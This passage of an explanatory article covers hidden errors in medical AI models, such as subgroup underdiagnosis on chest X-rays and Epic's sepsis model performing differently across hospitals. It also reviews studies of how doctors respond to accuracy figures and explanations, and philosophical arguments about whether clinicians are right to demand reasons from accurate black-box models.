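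The groups that the networks wrongly cleared most often also had the fewest false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the networks leaned towards calling these patients healthy, rather than just making more random errors. Using a single threshold for everyone could have this effect if a network gives lower scores to groups in which disease is less common, and the patients under 20 were ill far less often. That explanation would not make the pattern any safer for a sick 19-year-old. As with the overweight adults above, a "no finding" was more likely to be correct for younger patients than for older ones, so doctors would have little reason to suspect a problem.

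The labels may be part of the cause. Software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and doctors are known to underdiagnose some of the same groups. If a radiologist overlooked a woman's disease, she is labeled healthy, and a network that also overlooks it is scored as correct. An explanation can't reveal this error on its own, because even a perfectly faithful one would show only how the network reached the radiologist's conclusion.

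Setting a separate threshold for each group is an obvious fix, but small groups provide too few cases to set one reliably, and the number of groups grows quickly when patient characteristics are combined. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* also describes a 2024 study which found that a model adjusted to treat groups equally at one hospital did not necessarily do so at another.

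Newer types of model have the same weakness. Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, and the best ones can match radiologists on some findings. In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reported a gap of around 20 percent in underdiagnosis between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

### The same model in another hospital

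Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, sells a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. It was a form of logistic regression, not a neural network, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, well below Epic's own figure. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a later review, reports that the model caught 33 percent of the sepsis cases in that test and that 12 percent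 of its alerts were correct. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the hospitalisations, so the model missed roughly 1,800 of 2,700 cases.

The two evaluations also defined sepsis differently, so their AUCs measured success at somewhat different tasks. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

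Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it across 227,091 encounters at four health systems. It outperformed the old version at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But to catch 60 percent of cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold. Even with the threshold set for each site, between 74 and 87 percent of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

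An explanation would have helped doctors notice one flaw in the first version, its use of antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who saw "antibiotics" at the top of a list of reasons would have realised that the alert was partly based on a colleague's existing suspicion. The doctor could not have learned from the same list that two thirds of cases never triggered an alert.

The model that performs best where it was developed is usually also the best on average elsewhere, as developers often assume, but that average can hide many images for which the opposite is true. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 networks on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 images from a different hospital system. Networks that were more accurate on the original collections were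 generally more accurate on the new images too, with a correlation of 0.86. The team then used a program to search the new images for a subset where this relationship reversed, and it found one containing 55,000 images, 77 percent of the total, with a correlation of −0.60.

An invented example shows how both can be true. At a new hospital with 100 patients, model A diagnoses 81 correctly and model B diagnoses 77. In one group of 23 patients, A gets 21 right and B gets 15. Among the other 77, A gets 60 right and B gets 62. The hospital buys A because its average is better, although B would have been the better choice for the group that includes most of its patients.

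A program that searches for a bad subset will tend to find one, so the result needs checking. Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images with one set of networks and tested the result on others. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and nearly disappeared in the images that networks most often got wrong, so difficult images alone don't explain the reversal. The networks with better overall results did worse on patients with disease of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged heart and central chest. MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best model could be the worst for up to 75 percent of new data. That claim goes further than a correlation of −0.60, which is a tendency with many exceptions.

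### The pneumonia network that Caruana withheld

A better test would have revealed the errors in all these cases. A pneumonia study from the mid-1990s is more troubling because the patients the model could have endangered were among those it got right.

Rich Caruana, then a graduate student, trained a neural network to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. According to Caruana (2017), the aim was to send low-risk patients home with antibiotics and admit high-risk patients. The neural network was the most accurate of several methods the project compared, but when asked, Caruana said it would not be safe to use on patients.

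He told the story to Microsoft Research (2018). A friend at another university had used the same data to train a different kind of model that produces readable rules. One night it produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The doctors on the project were alarmed because they considered asthma a serious risk factor.

The rule nevertheless matched the data, in which patients with asthma died at almost half the rate of the others. These patients pay attention to their breathing, so they notice pneumonia early, and they usually have a doctor already. Hospitals considered them high-risk and treated them fast and aggressively, often in intensive care. The treatment kept them alive, so they looked low-risk in the data. If a model had used this pattern to send them home, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

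Measuring the network's accuracy could not have revealed this problem. The patients in the test set had received the same fast treatment, so predicting a low risk for those with asthma was correct and raised the network's score. The predictions would have become wrong only once doctors acted on them. Caruana points out that an insurer who only wanted to forecast deaths could have used the same model without harm.

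He assumed his network had also learned the asthma pattern and thought he could probably remove it. But the question "what else did the neural net learn that's similarly risky?" scared him. The project used logistic regression instead.

Caruana got a partial answer years later, when he, Lou and colleagues returned to pneumonia in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They used an additive model, a type in which a person can read off the effect of each input. Trained on the old data, it showed the asthma pattern again, along with two that the rules had never revealed, in which heart disease and chest pain also appeared to protect patients. People with a history of heart trouble call an ambulance when their chest feels wrong, and hospitals see them first. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says he believes the original network had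 learned these patterns too.

A readable model showed the pattern, but doctors could see that it was dangerous only because they knew how hospitals treat asthma. If the pattern had involved something less familiar, they might well have accepted it or even taken it for a discovery.

### Why the errors stay out of sight

How much a clinic learns about a model's errors from using it depends largely on which patients the clinic tests afterwards. Of the 10,000 adults in the example at the start, the network flags 1,160, and antibody tests confirm type 1 in 980 of them. If the clinic tests nobody else, its records will contain 980 people with type 1, all of whom the network flagged, so the network's sensitivity will appear to be 100 percent.

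The 20 missed patients are among the 8,840 the network cleared. A clinic that tested cleared patients at random would find one missed patient for every 442 tests. If it happened to suspect overweight patients over 50 and tested only those, it would need about 280 tests to find one. Few clinics would pay for this without a reason to think something was wrong. The Indian eye-screening programme did something similar, using a random sample that included patients the system had cleared.

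Doctors are therefore more likely to catch a wrong diagnosis than a missed one. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that a patient with a wrong diagnosis still sees a doctor, who can use other evidence to correct it, whereas a patient whom a model wrongly calls healthy may get no attention. Signs of a missed diagnosis can also appear late. An adult with type 1 diabetes whom the network has cleared of it may manage for months or years on tablets for type 2 while the pancreas still makes some insulin. When the tablets stop working, the doctor may well conclude that the type 2 has got worse.

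Sometimes the recorded outcome depends on what doctors did. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected when a doctor had ordered a culture of a body fluid and given at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert that prompts these steps makes the patient more likely to be recorded as a sepsis case, and a patient who doesn't receive them isn't counted. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new model was introduced, so the alerts probably created few extra cases. The study also left out 9.8 to 30.1 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site. These patients met the criteria within their first hour, before a blood count was available, and the researchers disregarded scores from that period on Epic's advice.

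A model's score is often close to 0 or 1 even when it is wrong, so doctors can't rely on the score to reveal a mistake. HbA1c, for example, is reported in two units, and 7.6 percent equals 60 mmol/mol. If a clinic's software sends the number 60 to a network that takes percentages, the value is far higher than any real patient's. The network multiplies it by its weights as usual, and the final score could easily be 0.99 or 0.01. If an explanation listed HbA1c as the overwhelming reason for the score, a doctor could check the value and would probably find the mistake.

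Subtler changes are harder to check. *CURE-OOD* (2026) looked at models that predict cancer patients' survival from scans. Scans made with unfamiliar exposure times or X-ray tube currents tended to produce larger raw outputs than scans made with familiar settings, so the scanner's settings alone could change how confident a model appeared.

Software can try to detect unfamiliar inputs and have the model withhold its answer, but a more accurate model does not necessarily make such inputs easier to detect. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of a classifier for ordinary photographs. Unfamiliar images were easier to detect with more accurate versions, up to an accuracy of about 76 percent, but the training techniques that raised accuracy further tended to make detection harder.

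## How do doctors respond when told that a model is highly accurate?

Long before doctors were offered neural networks, they had a diagnostic program that outperformed their senior colleagues. Tim de Dombal and his team at the General Infirmary in Leeds built it in the early 1970s for acute abdominal pain, where surgeons must quickly decide whether a patient has appendicitis, a perforated ulcer or something that will pass by itself. In a later commentary, Hasman describes a trial that compared the program with doctors in real time on 304 patients. The program correctly diagnosed 91.8 percent of cases, compared with 79.6 percent for the most senior doctor to see each patient.

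The program drew on about 600 earlier case histories. It stored how common each disease was and how often each symptom occurred with it, and combined these figures with Bayes' theorem:

P(disease | symptoms) ∝ P(disease) × P(symptom 1 | disease) × P(symptom 2 | disease) × …

The program calculated the right-hand side for every disease on its list and scaled the results so that they added up to 1. Suppose that 30 of 100 patients have appendicitis and 70 have harmless pain, and that the pain has moved to the lower right in 60 percent of those with appendicitis and 10 percent of the others. The pain has then moved in 18 patients with appendicitis and 7 without, so a patient whose pain has moved has an 18 in 25, or 72 percent, chance of appendicitis. The program would update the 72 percent in the same way for the next symptom. The formula overcounts symptoms that tend to occur together, because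 it treats them as independent. But the program was not a black box, because a doctor could look up every number and redo the multiplication by hand.

A larger trial in eight British centres also went well, with the share of correct initial diagnoses rising from 45.6 to 65.3 percent. Operations that found nothing to treat fell by almost half, and so did the share of appendicitis patients whose appendix had burst. The computer's advice may not explain all of the improvement, since doctors using the system also recorded symptoms on structured forms and received feedback on their diagnoses.

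Seven health districts in north-west England began a trial of the system in 1987. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, report that only two still used it routinely after 12 months, despite good reports from elsewhere. The other five gave up an accurate program whose workings they could inspect, so something other than a lack of reasons for its diagnoses must have put them off.

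### What doctors asked for in 1980

While the Leeds program was spreading, researchers in the United States asked doctors what they wanted from such systems. In *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) had 146 physicians rate 15 possible demands from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The table gives the average rating for seven of these demands.

| A diagnostic program should… | Average rating |
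|---|---|
| explain its decisions to physicians | +1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | +1.14 |
| make tests and treatments more cost-efficient | +0.85 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | +0.64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

The physicians rated the ability to explain decisions highest of the 15 demands in the survey, and they agreed on it more than on any other. They were much more divided over whether a system must never make an incorrect diagnosis. These results don't show that they valued explanations above accuracy, because they weren't asked to choose between the two. None of the statements was about high accuracy, and the two about errors required a system to make none, which doctors don't expect of their colleagues either.

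The sample was also unusual. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or doctors affiliated with it. Those on the course had higher hopes for computers than the others did, but their demands were no different. The survey also covered 29 people on the course who were not physicians and worked in medical research or computing. They rated explanations at +1.78, so doctors were not the only ones who wanted them.

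These doctors were not hostile to computers either. On average they accepted 5.5 of the eight medical uses that the questionnaire described, and they thought a program was unlikely to waste their time. They leaned slightly towards expecting more government control, higher costs and patients who blamed the computer for mistakes. Surgeons accepted 4.35 uses on average, compared with 6.03 among doctors in specialties such as internal medicine and paediatrics. The Leeds program was made for surgical patients, so it may have had a less receptive audience than most programs.

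### Telling people the figure

Two recent experiments come closer to the case of a doctor who hears that a model is 98 percent accurate. One, a controlled study discussed in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), compared five ways of telling 272 participants how well an AI performs. Stating the overall accuracy, which the paper calls the most common approach in practice, did not improve participants' decisions. Telling them how the AI had done on earlier cases resembling the present one did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. The paper's summary does not identify the participants as doctors, so the result may not fully apply in clinics.

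The result is still plausible, because doctors see the same "98 percent" for every patient. If the model is better than the doctor on average, that figure is a reason to follow the model every time, including when it is wrong. The invented diabetes network, for example, had a sensitivity of only 65 percent for overweight patients over 50. A doctor who saw that figure for such a patient would know to follow up a "no" with an antibody test. This kind of information, how often the model has been right on similar past cases, is called local reliability. Participants who received it made better decisions but did not report understanding the AI any better.

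The most detailed results come from Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*. They recruited 121 people who treat patients remotely in the United States: 48 physicians, 60 physician assistants and 13 nurse practitioners. Each had to decide from a description and a smartphone photograph of the throat whether a patient had strep throat, a bacterial infection that doctors treat with antibiotics. For the first four patients, the participants saw the Modified Centor Score, a familiar points system based on age, fever, cough, swollen neck glands and the state of the tonsils. For the next four, they saw a positive or negative diagnosis from an AI, along with one of three additions chosen at random:

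- performance figures for the AI, such as its sensitivity and specificity, next to those of the standard rapid test
- feature scores, a bar chart of how much redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and a "strawberry" tongue had each contributed
- examples, namely two similar patients with the same diagnosis and two with the opposite one

| | Centor score | AI with performance figures | AI with feature scores | AI with examples |
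|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 121 | 39 | 39 | 43 |
| Agreed with the advice | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Sensitivity of their diagnoses | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Specificity of their diagnoses | 75% | 77% | 65% | 90% |
| Wanted a strep test for patients without strep | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |
| Trust in the advice (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Understanding of the system (1 to 7) | 5.20 | 4.68 | 4.97 | 4.82 |

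Participants agreed with the AI much more often than with the Centor score but reported trusting it less. When the AI came with performance figures or feature scores, trust was significantly lower than for the Centor score, and participants requested significantly more tests for patients who did not have strep. Neither difference was significant when the AI came with examples. The AI did significantly worse than the Centor score on trust, understanding and unnecessary tests together only when it came with performance figures. These three measures did not differ significantly among the AI groups, but agreement was significantly higher with examples than with feature scores.

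The jump in agreement from 42 percent is weak evidence about the AI, because the Centor score gave patients who had strep only an 11 to 17 percent likelihood of having it. Participants who saw this and answered "negative" chose the more likely answer, but Gomez and colleagues counted it as disagreeing with the score. Each participant also judged only four patients with each kind of help. Nobody saw the AI's diagnosis on its own, so the experiment can't show what difference adding the performance figures made.

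Instead of using a working AI, the researchers wrote its answers themselves and made all of them correct, without telling the participants. Anyone who disagreed with the AI was therefore wrong. Participants who saw the performance figures overruled a correct diagnosis in 31 percent of cases. Rejecting a model that is right is called underreliance. Because the AI never gave a wrong diagnosis, it is unknown how many participants would have followed one.

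### Explanations in surveys and interviews

Most doctors say they want explanations when asked directly. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports that 88 percent of 33 respondents agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis, and 64 percent agreed strongly. About 15 percent of the respondents were medical students, and nearly two thirds said they had no experience with diagnostic AI. Many were therefore saying what they wanted from tools they had not used, and it is easy to agree in a questionnaire that explanations matter.

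The same respondents then judged chest X-rays with eight kinds of explanation, and with none. They rated the heat map as harder to understand and less usable in practice than no explanation at all. Their favourite was a box around the suspicious area with a written report. Half of the AI diagnoses they saw were wrong, and they trusted 50 percent of the wrong ones. Even with the box and report, 32 percent of diagnoses were false and another 20 percent partly false. Evidently, people who insist on reasons can still be prone to overreliance, or following a model when it is wrong.

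Other surveys rank explanations lower. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez surveyed 41 health professionals and interviewed six. The professionals ranked clinical validation and freedom from bias above explainability as grounds for trusting an AI, but they still consistently asked for explanations. The researchers warn that people already interested in AI may have been more likely to answer their emails, and that the sample was concentrated in the Spanish region of Navarra. A doctor may trust a tool because someone has tested it properly, and still want an explanation for a different purpose, such as deciding what to examine next.

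Some clinicians say they can do without reasons. *Contrasting Attitudes Towards Current and Future AI Applications for Computerised Interpretation* (2024) reports interviews about software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Most of the clinicians had no particular preference for knowing how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. One said of clinical practice, "I actually want to know less", because staff are already overwhelmed with information. Another pointed out that the ECG software now in use doesn't explain its results either.

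These answers conflict with the 88 percent less than they seem to. No test result meets the condition "guaranteed" for a new hospital or an unusual patient. Doctors can also check ECG software's conclusion in seconds, because they have the tracing in front of them and have learned to read it. Many diagnostic models don't allow this kind of check. For example, a doctor can't quickly verify a type 1 diabetes score of 0.83 that comes from 347 items in a patient's record.

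### When the wish for reasons is strongest

Interviews in intensive care suggest that clinicians want explanations more in some situations than in others. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australia about a tool that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. They conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and when its output conflicts with the clinician's own view. Explanations also matter more for a difficult diagnosis than for allocating beds, and more to junior staff than to senior staff. Twelve of the 14 participants said that trust depended on how well the tool matched their own thinking.

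The interviewers also showed the 14 clinicians a correct alert with two conflicting explanations. One listed first the vital sign that had set off the hospital's existing alarm, and the other didn't include it among its three main factors. The conflict bothered the clinicians less than one might expect. Six said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and a senior nurse said of an alert with a poor explanation, "I would probably always take that seriously". Staff respond to this kind of alert by checking on the patient, who is usually a few steps away, and what they find matters more than the explanation. Both alerts in the exercise were correct, so the clinicians never had to use an explanation to catch a wrong alert.

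*Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) reports similar views from 16 people working in HIV care in South Carolina, four of them physicians. The participants tried a prototype that showed a patient's risk of treatment failure and the factors behind it. Their trust was conditional, and both explanations and actionable advice mattered to them. They interpreted the predictions through familiar measures such as laboratory results, but considered a patient's social circumstances central to their own assessment of risk. A doctor who knows something important that a model leaves out has a good reason to depart from its score.

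Neither study followed clinicians over months of use. Rahman and colleagues interviewed each person for 45 to 60 minutes, and none of the 14 had worked with AI-driven decision support. Wu and colleagues showed three prepared cases without a running model. The claim that explanations become less important over time therefore rests mostly on clinicians' predictions about themselves. It is plausible, since doctors rely on many laboratory tests whose chemistry they could not describe. A survey of Spanish professionals and students, *Perceptions of health care perceptions regarding trust in medical artificial intelligence*, also found that people more familiar with AI trusted it more, though people who trust a technology may be quicker to try it.

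Experience seems to change how doctors check a model as well as how much they want it to explain. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics valued the system's explanations above its predictions. In screen recordings of 12 of them, the nine senior clinicians went back to the patient data to test the model, while the three juniors relied more on the system's summary. With only three juniors, this is a hint at most, but it is compatible with the intensive care interviews, since someone who can test a conclusion against the data has less need of a ready-made explanation.

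Developers may misjudge what doctors are asking for. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance metrics, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it in their own setting. If a doctor asks "why should I start insulin?", a manufacturer who replies that the model is 98 percent accurate has misunderstood the question, as has one who replies with a diagram of the network's layers.

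### What doctors do with good advice

Researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists through companies that provide remote readings, and had them diagnose past patients with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Seeing the history improved their diagnoses on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI on its own was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

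The radiologists made two mistakes in combining the AI's view with their own. The first was to give the AI too little weight. Take a radiologist who considers a disease as likely as not, so that the odds are 1 to 1, and who receives a prediction that should multiply the odds by 9. The right conclusion is odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 90 percent. A radiologist who gives the prediction half its proper weight multiplies the odds by the square root of 9, which is 3, and ends up at only 75 percent. (These numbers are invented, but the underweighting was real.)

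The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own. But both had looked at the same X-ray and could have responded to the same faint shadow. If they did, the AI's agreement adds less than a second opinion based on new evidence would. Doctors who ignore this overlap become too confident when the AI agrees with them. Telling the radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the first mistake but could make this one worse. A higher accuracy figure wouldn't help with it either, because accuracy doesn't measure how often the doctor and the model are wrong about the same patients.

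Underreliance also occurs outside medicine. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), members of the public worked through two batches of ten tasks with advice from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. They got 64 percent right, so they would have done better by copying its answers. On average, they estimated that the AI had solved about 5.8 tasks out of ten and that they had solved about 6.5 with its advice. A doctor who overrules a good model may therefore be showing a common human habit rather than one specific to the profession.

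Doctors and AI agreed much more often in other medical experiments. Campagner and colleagues (2026) analysed four of them, with 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions, and found that up to 81 percent of decisions agreed with the AI. That figure includes cases in which the clinician would have reached the same answer alone, so it doesn't show how often the AI's advice influenced the decision. To measure reliance, an experimenter has to record the clinician's diagnosis before the AI gives its own, then count how often the clinician changes it.

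### Is "resist" the right word?

Opaque medical tools have come into widespread use, although doctors are commonly described as resisting accurate AI because it cannot give reasons. If that description were right, doctors should accept transparent tools more readily than opaque ones of the same quality, but the record of use doesn't clearly show this. Five of seven English districts dropped the Leeds program, whose calculation anyone could follow. Clinicians routinely use ECG software that some of them describe as a black box. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model without being able to inspect it fully, and the Indian eye-screening system has assessed more than 600,000 people. Hospital managers and health programmes made many of these choices, so widespread use doesn't prove that individual doctors were content.

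Personal experience of diagnostic AI is still limited in the groups that researchers have questioned, so not having used it is little evidence of resistance. Of Wagner and Schlippe's 33 respondents, 63 percent said they had no such experience and 27 percent reported positive experiences. Most participants in the larger Spanish survey described their familiarity with AI as low or moderate.

Doctors who do get advice often respond with something between acceptance and refusal. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive care clinicians considered an AI's recommendations for treating sepsis. They sometimes ignored or followed the advice, but they also adopted parts of a recommendation and rejected or postponed others. An unexpected explanation could prompt them to consider more factors. One clinician was surprised to learn that a recommendation was based on a change in blood urea nitrogen,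 a marker of kidney function. Recording only whether clinicians followed the advice would make much of this look like resistance.

Advice can also affect doctors who don't take it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) analysed written comments from 158 participants in another sepsis experiment. Seven wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient or reassess the case. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Seven is a small share of the participants, and their comments don't show that they made better decisions. The form of the advice also mattered. Some participants who saw several divergent options found them confusing, and 23 of those who saw only treatments to avoid would have preferred advice on what to do.

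Besides a lack of reasons, at least five things could lead doctors to turn a tool down, and one is the extra work of using it. Availability at any time and place ranked second among the demands in 1980, and one of the doctors whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed said that people use the tools that "require the least amount of effort". Users of the early systems had to type a patient's symptoms into a separate program, which takes time that an emergency department may not have.

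The influence of liability is harder to measure. The clinicians in the Dutch interviews mostly left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, but reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with an AI's errors. Doctors in that position still have to answer for their decisions, so they may ask for reasons partly to protect themselves, since an explanation might make a decision easier to justify afterwards.

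Doctors may also lack evidence from their own hospital. Nine of the 14 intensive care clinicians mentioned evidence or clinical usefulness as a condition of trust, and one doctor said that proof from the same type of hospital with similar electronic systems would build trust faster. Doctors have reason to ask where a model's accuracy was measured, since the performance of Epic's sepsis model ranged from worse than guessing to fairly good depending on the hospital.

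Too many alerts are another cause. The intensive care clinicians said that frequent false alarms would erode their trust and that staff would stop responding. Even the updated sepsis model was wrong about at least 74 percent of the patients it flagged at each threshold tested. A doctor can reasonably doubt any one of those alerts, provided they still look at the patient, but it is hard for others to tell this doubt from stubbornness.

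The last of the five is what psychologists call algorithm aversion. People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake tend to lose confidence in it, often more than they would in a person who made the same mistake, and may stop using it even when it is more accurate than a person. A doctor using the invented diabetes network would often see it make mistakes. If the doctor orders antibody tests for all 116 patients it flagged in the earlier example of 1,000 adults, almost one flag in six will turn out to be wrong. The 882 patients it correctly cleared account for most of its 98 percent accuracy, but they get no antibody test, so the doctor never sees those successes confirmed.

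## Is a doctor right to demand reasons from an accurate model?

A doctor may lose faith in the diabetes network because antibody tests reveal only its false alarms. That doctor is judging it on a skewed sample, which better feedback could correct. Other doctors accept the 98 percent figure and still want reasons. Reasons might help them catch a mistake, combine the output with other facts, answer a patient's questions or take responsibility for a decision. These arguments rest on different premises, so some would fail if the model were good enough and others would not. To see which, suppose researchers had shown that the network outperforms doctors in every subgroup of patients. In practice that would be very hard to show, because errors can go unnoticed in subtypes that nobody has labelled.

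### What reasons could do for a doctor

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, a 2025 paper on the black-box problem in medicine, describes two worries about single cases. Clinicians who cannot follow a model's reasoning cannot detect bias or spurious reasoning behind an output, and they have no rational way to settle a disagreement with it. The argument that reasons would help assumes that the model still makes mistakes, that its explanations look different when it does, and that the doctor overrules it on the right occasions. The last assumption is the most demanding. Among 1,000 adults, the network is right about 980 and wrong about 20. If its explanations enable a doctor to correct half of the errors, the doctor gains 10 correct diagnoses but loses the gain again by overruling 10 of the 980 correct ones, about 1 percent. For a model with error rate e, a doctor who overrules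 a share c of its wrong outputs and a share w of its right ones does better than the model alone only if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

If a network is wrong 2 percent of the time, a doctor who overrides it improves accuracy only when the share of its errors the doctor corrects is more than 49 times the share of its correct diagnoses the doctor spoils. In the strep throat experiment by Gomez and colleagues, clinicians who saw performance figures disagreed with the AI in 31 percent of the cases it got right. At that rate, a doctor using the diabetes network would spoil about 304 correct diagnoses in every 1,000 cases and fix at most 20 wrong ones.

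Doctors come out much better in this calculation if they respond to a suspicious reason by ordering an antibody test instead of overruling the model. An unnecessary test costs little, so they can afford to question many correct outputs. Even a model that outperforms doctors in every subgroup makes some mistakes, and reasons could still help doctors find them if they have a cheap way to check.

Doctors also know facts that the model was not given. A list of the model's inputs is often enough to show them which facts they can add to its output. But when an outside fact undermines one of the inputs, they need the reasons for that particular output, because they have to know how much the input contributed. Suppose that the 38-year-old man has been taking steroid tablets, which raise blood sugar, and that the network has no record of them. His high HbA1c is then weaker evidence about his type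 of diabetes. The doctor should discount the score of 0.83 heavily if HbA1c contributed most of it, but hardly at all if the man's age and BMI did.

This argument holds even under the supposition about subgroups, because if a man's record omits the steroids he takes, the network has assessed him without that information. The argument would fail if the model received everything the doctor knows, or if doctors adjusted scores so badly that they would do better to leave them unchanged.

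The patient's claim to an answer is a moral matter. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that medicine involves relations between people as well as the cure of disease, and that opacity deprives patients of answers to key questions about their treatment. A black box's calculations arguably cannot count as reasons, since nobody can follow or evaluate them. No accuracy result could refute this argument, but it doesn't settle which questions a doctor must answer. A man who may need insulin for life will want to know why his doctor believes he has type 1 diabetes, what could happen if he waits and what else he could do. His doctor can answer those questions with an antibody test and a conversation, even if nobody can explain the model's 0.83. This is harder when the model's output is the only evidence, for instance if a hospital refuses an operation because a model predicts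 that the patient would not survive it.

The argument from responsibility assumes that people can answer for a decision only if they understand its basis. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) reject this assumption. Doctors answer for how they use MRI scanners, even though they could not fully explain how the scanners work. They can defend relying on a scanner by citing its testing and intended use, and they could defend relying on a network in the same way. If the network outperformed doctors in every subgroup, a doctor who overruled it would have more to justify than one who followed it. Doctors would still have a duty to know the model's limits, but they could learn those limits from test results, without explanations of individual outputs.

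### The case for tested reliability

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that critics of black-box models hold them to a standard that medicine does not meet. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* quotes his best-known examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and they still do not know for certain why lithium stabilises mood.

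London also describes cases in which a plausible explanation misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that this was false. Researchers hoped beta-carotene would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but had to stop a trial early because more of those taking it developed cancer and died than in the control group. Doctors' own judgement isn't transparent either. When they adjust treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses, they rely on associations they may be unable to explain. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones a "lethal prejudice", because the extra errors harm patients.

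London draws a different lesson from the pneumonia network than Caruana did. He thinks the danger lay in using the model for a decision that its data could not support, and that a readable model would still have needed testing for that decision. He would restrict each model to the tasks on which it has been tested, much as regulators approve a drug for named conditions, and would compare it with standard care in trials that follow patients forward in time. He also warns that readable models make it easier to mistake associations for causes. Doctors might learn from a model that a negative cocaine test is associated with readmission to hospital, but this would not tell them how to prevent readmissions.

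Under London's rule, doctors could not have used the pneumonia network to decide whom to admit until someone had tested it for that purpose. But such a trial could have revealed the danger only by sending some patients with asthma home. Doctors noticed the danger from a readable rule before anyone was at risk, and London's argument does not remove that advantage.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the case for accuracy in 2020 with a hypothetical choice. A patient with cancer can have an AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works but cures 90 percent of patients, or a human surgeon who cures 80 percent. Hinton asked whether people would want the AI surgeon to be illegal, which would leave ten more patients in every hundred uncured.

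Durán and Jongsma offer a more general account of why someone may trust an opaque system. Their position, computational reliabilism, is that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that produces trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the process. They name four indicators of such a process:

- developers have checked it against known solutions and experimental data
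- analysts have tested whether its results reflect core features of the problem or merely a poor simplification in the model
- it has a history of use, including failures
- experts have assessed it

They also object that using a second program to explain a black box only moves the problem, since the doctor then has to trust the second program. They are not entirely consistent about transparency, since they first say that their account does not require it and later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

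Even a reliable result does not settle what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would think it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups can accept the prediction, so a better explanation of the algorithm would not end their disagreement. They need to discuss values with each other and with the parents.

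### Where the comparison with drugs and surgeons fails

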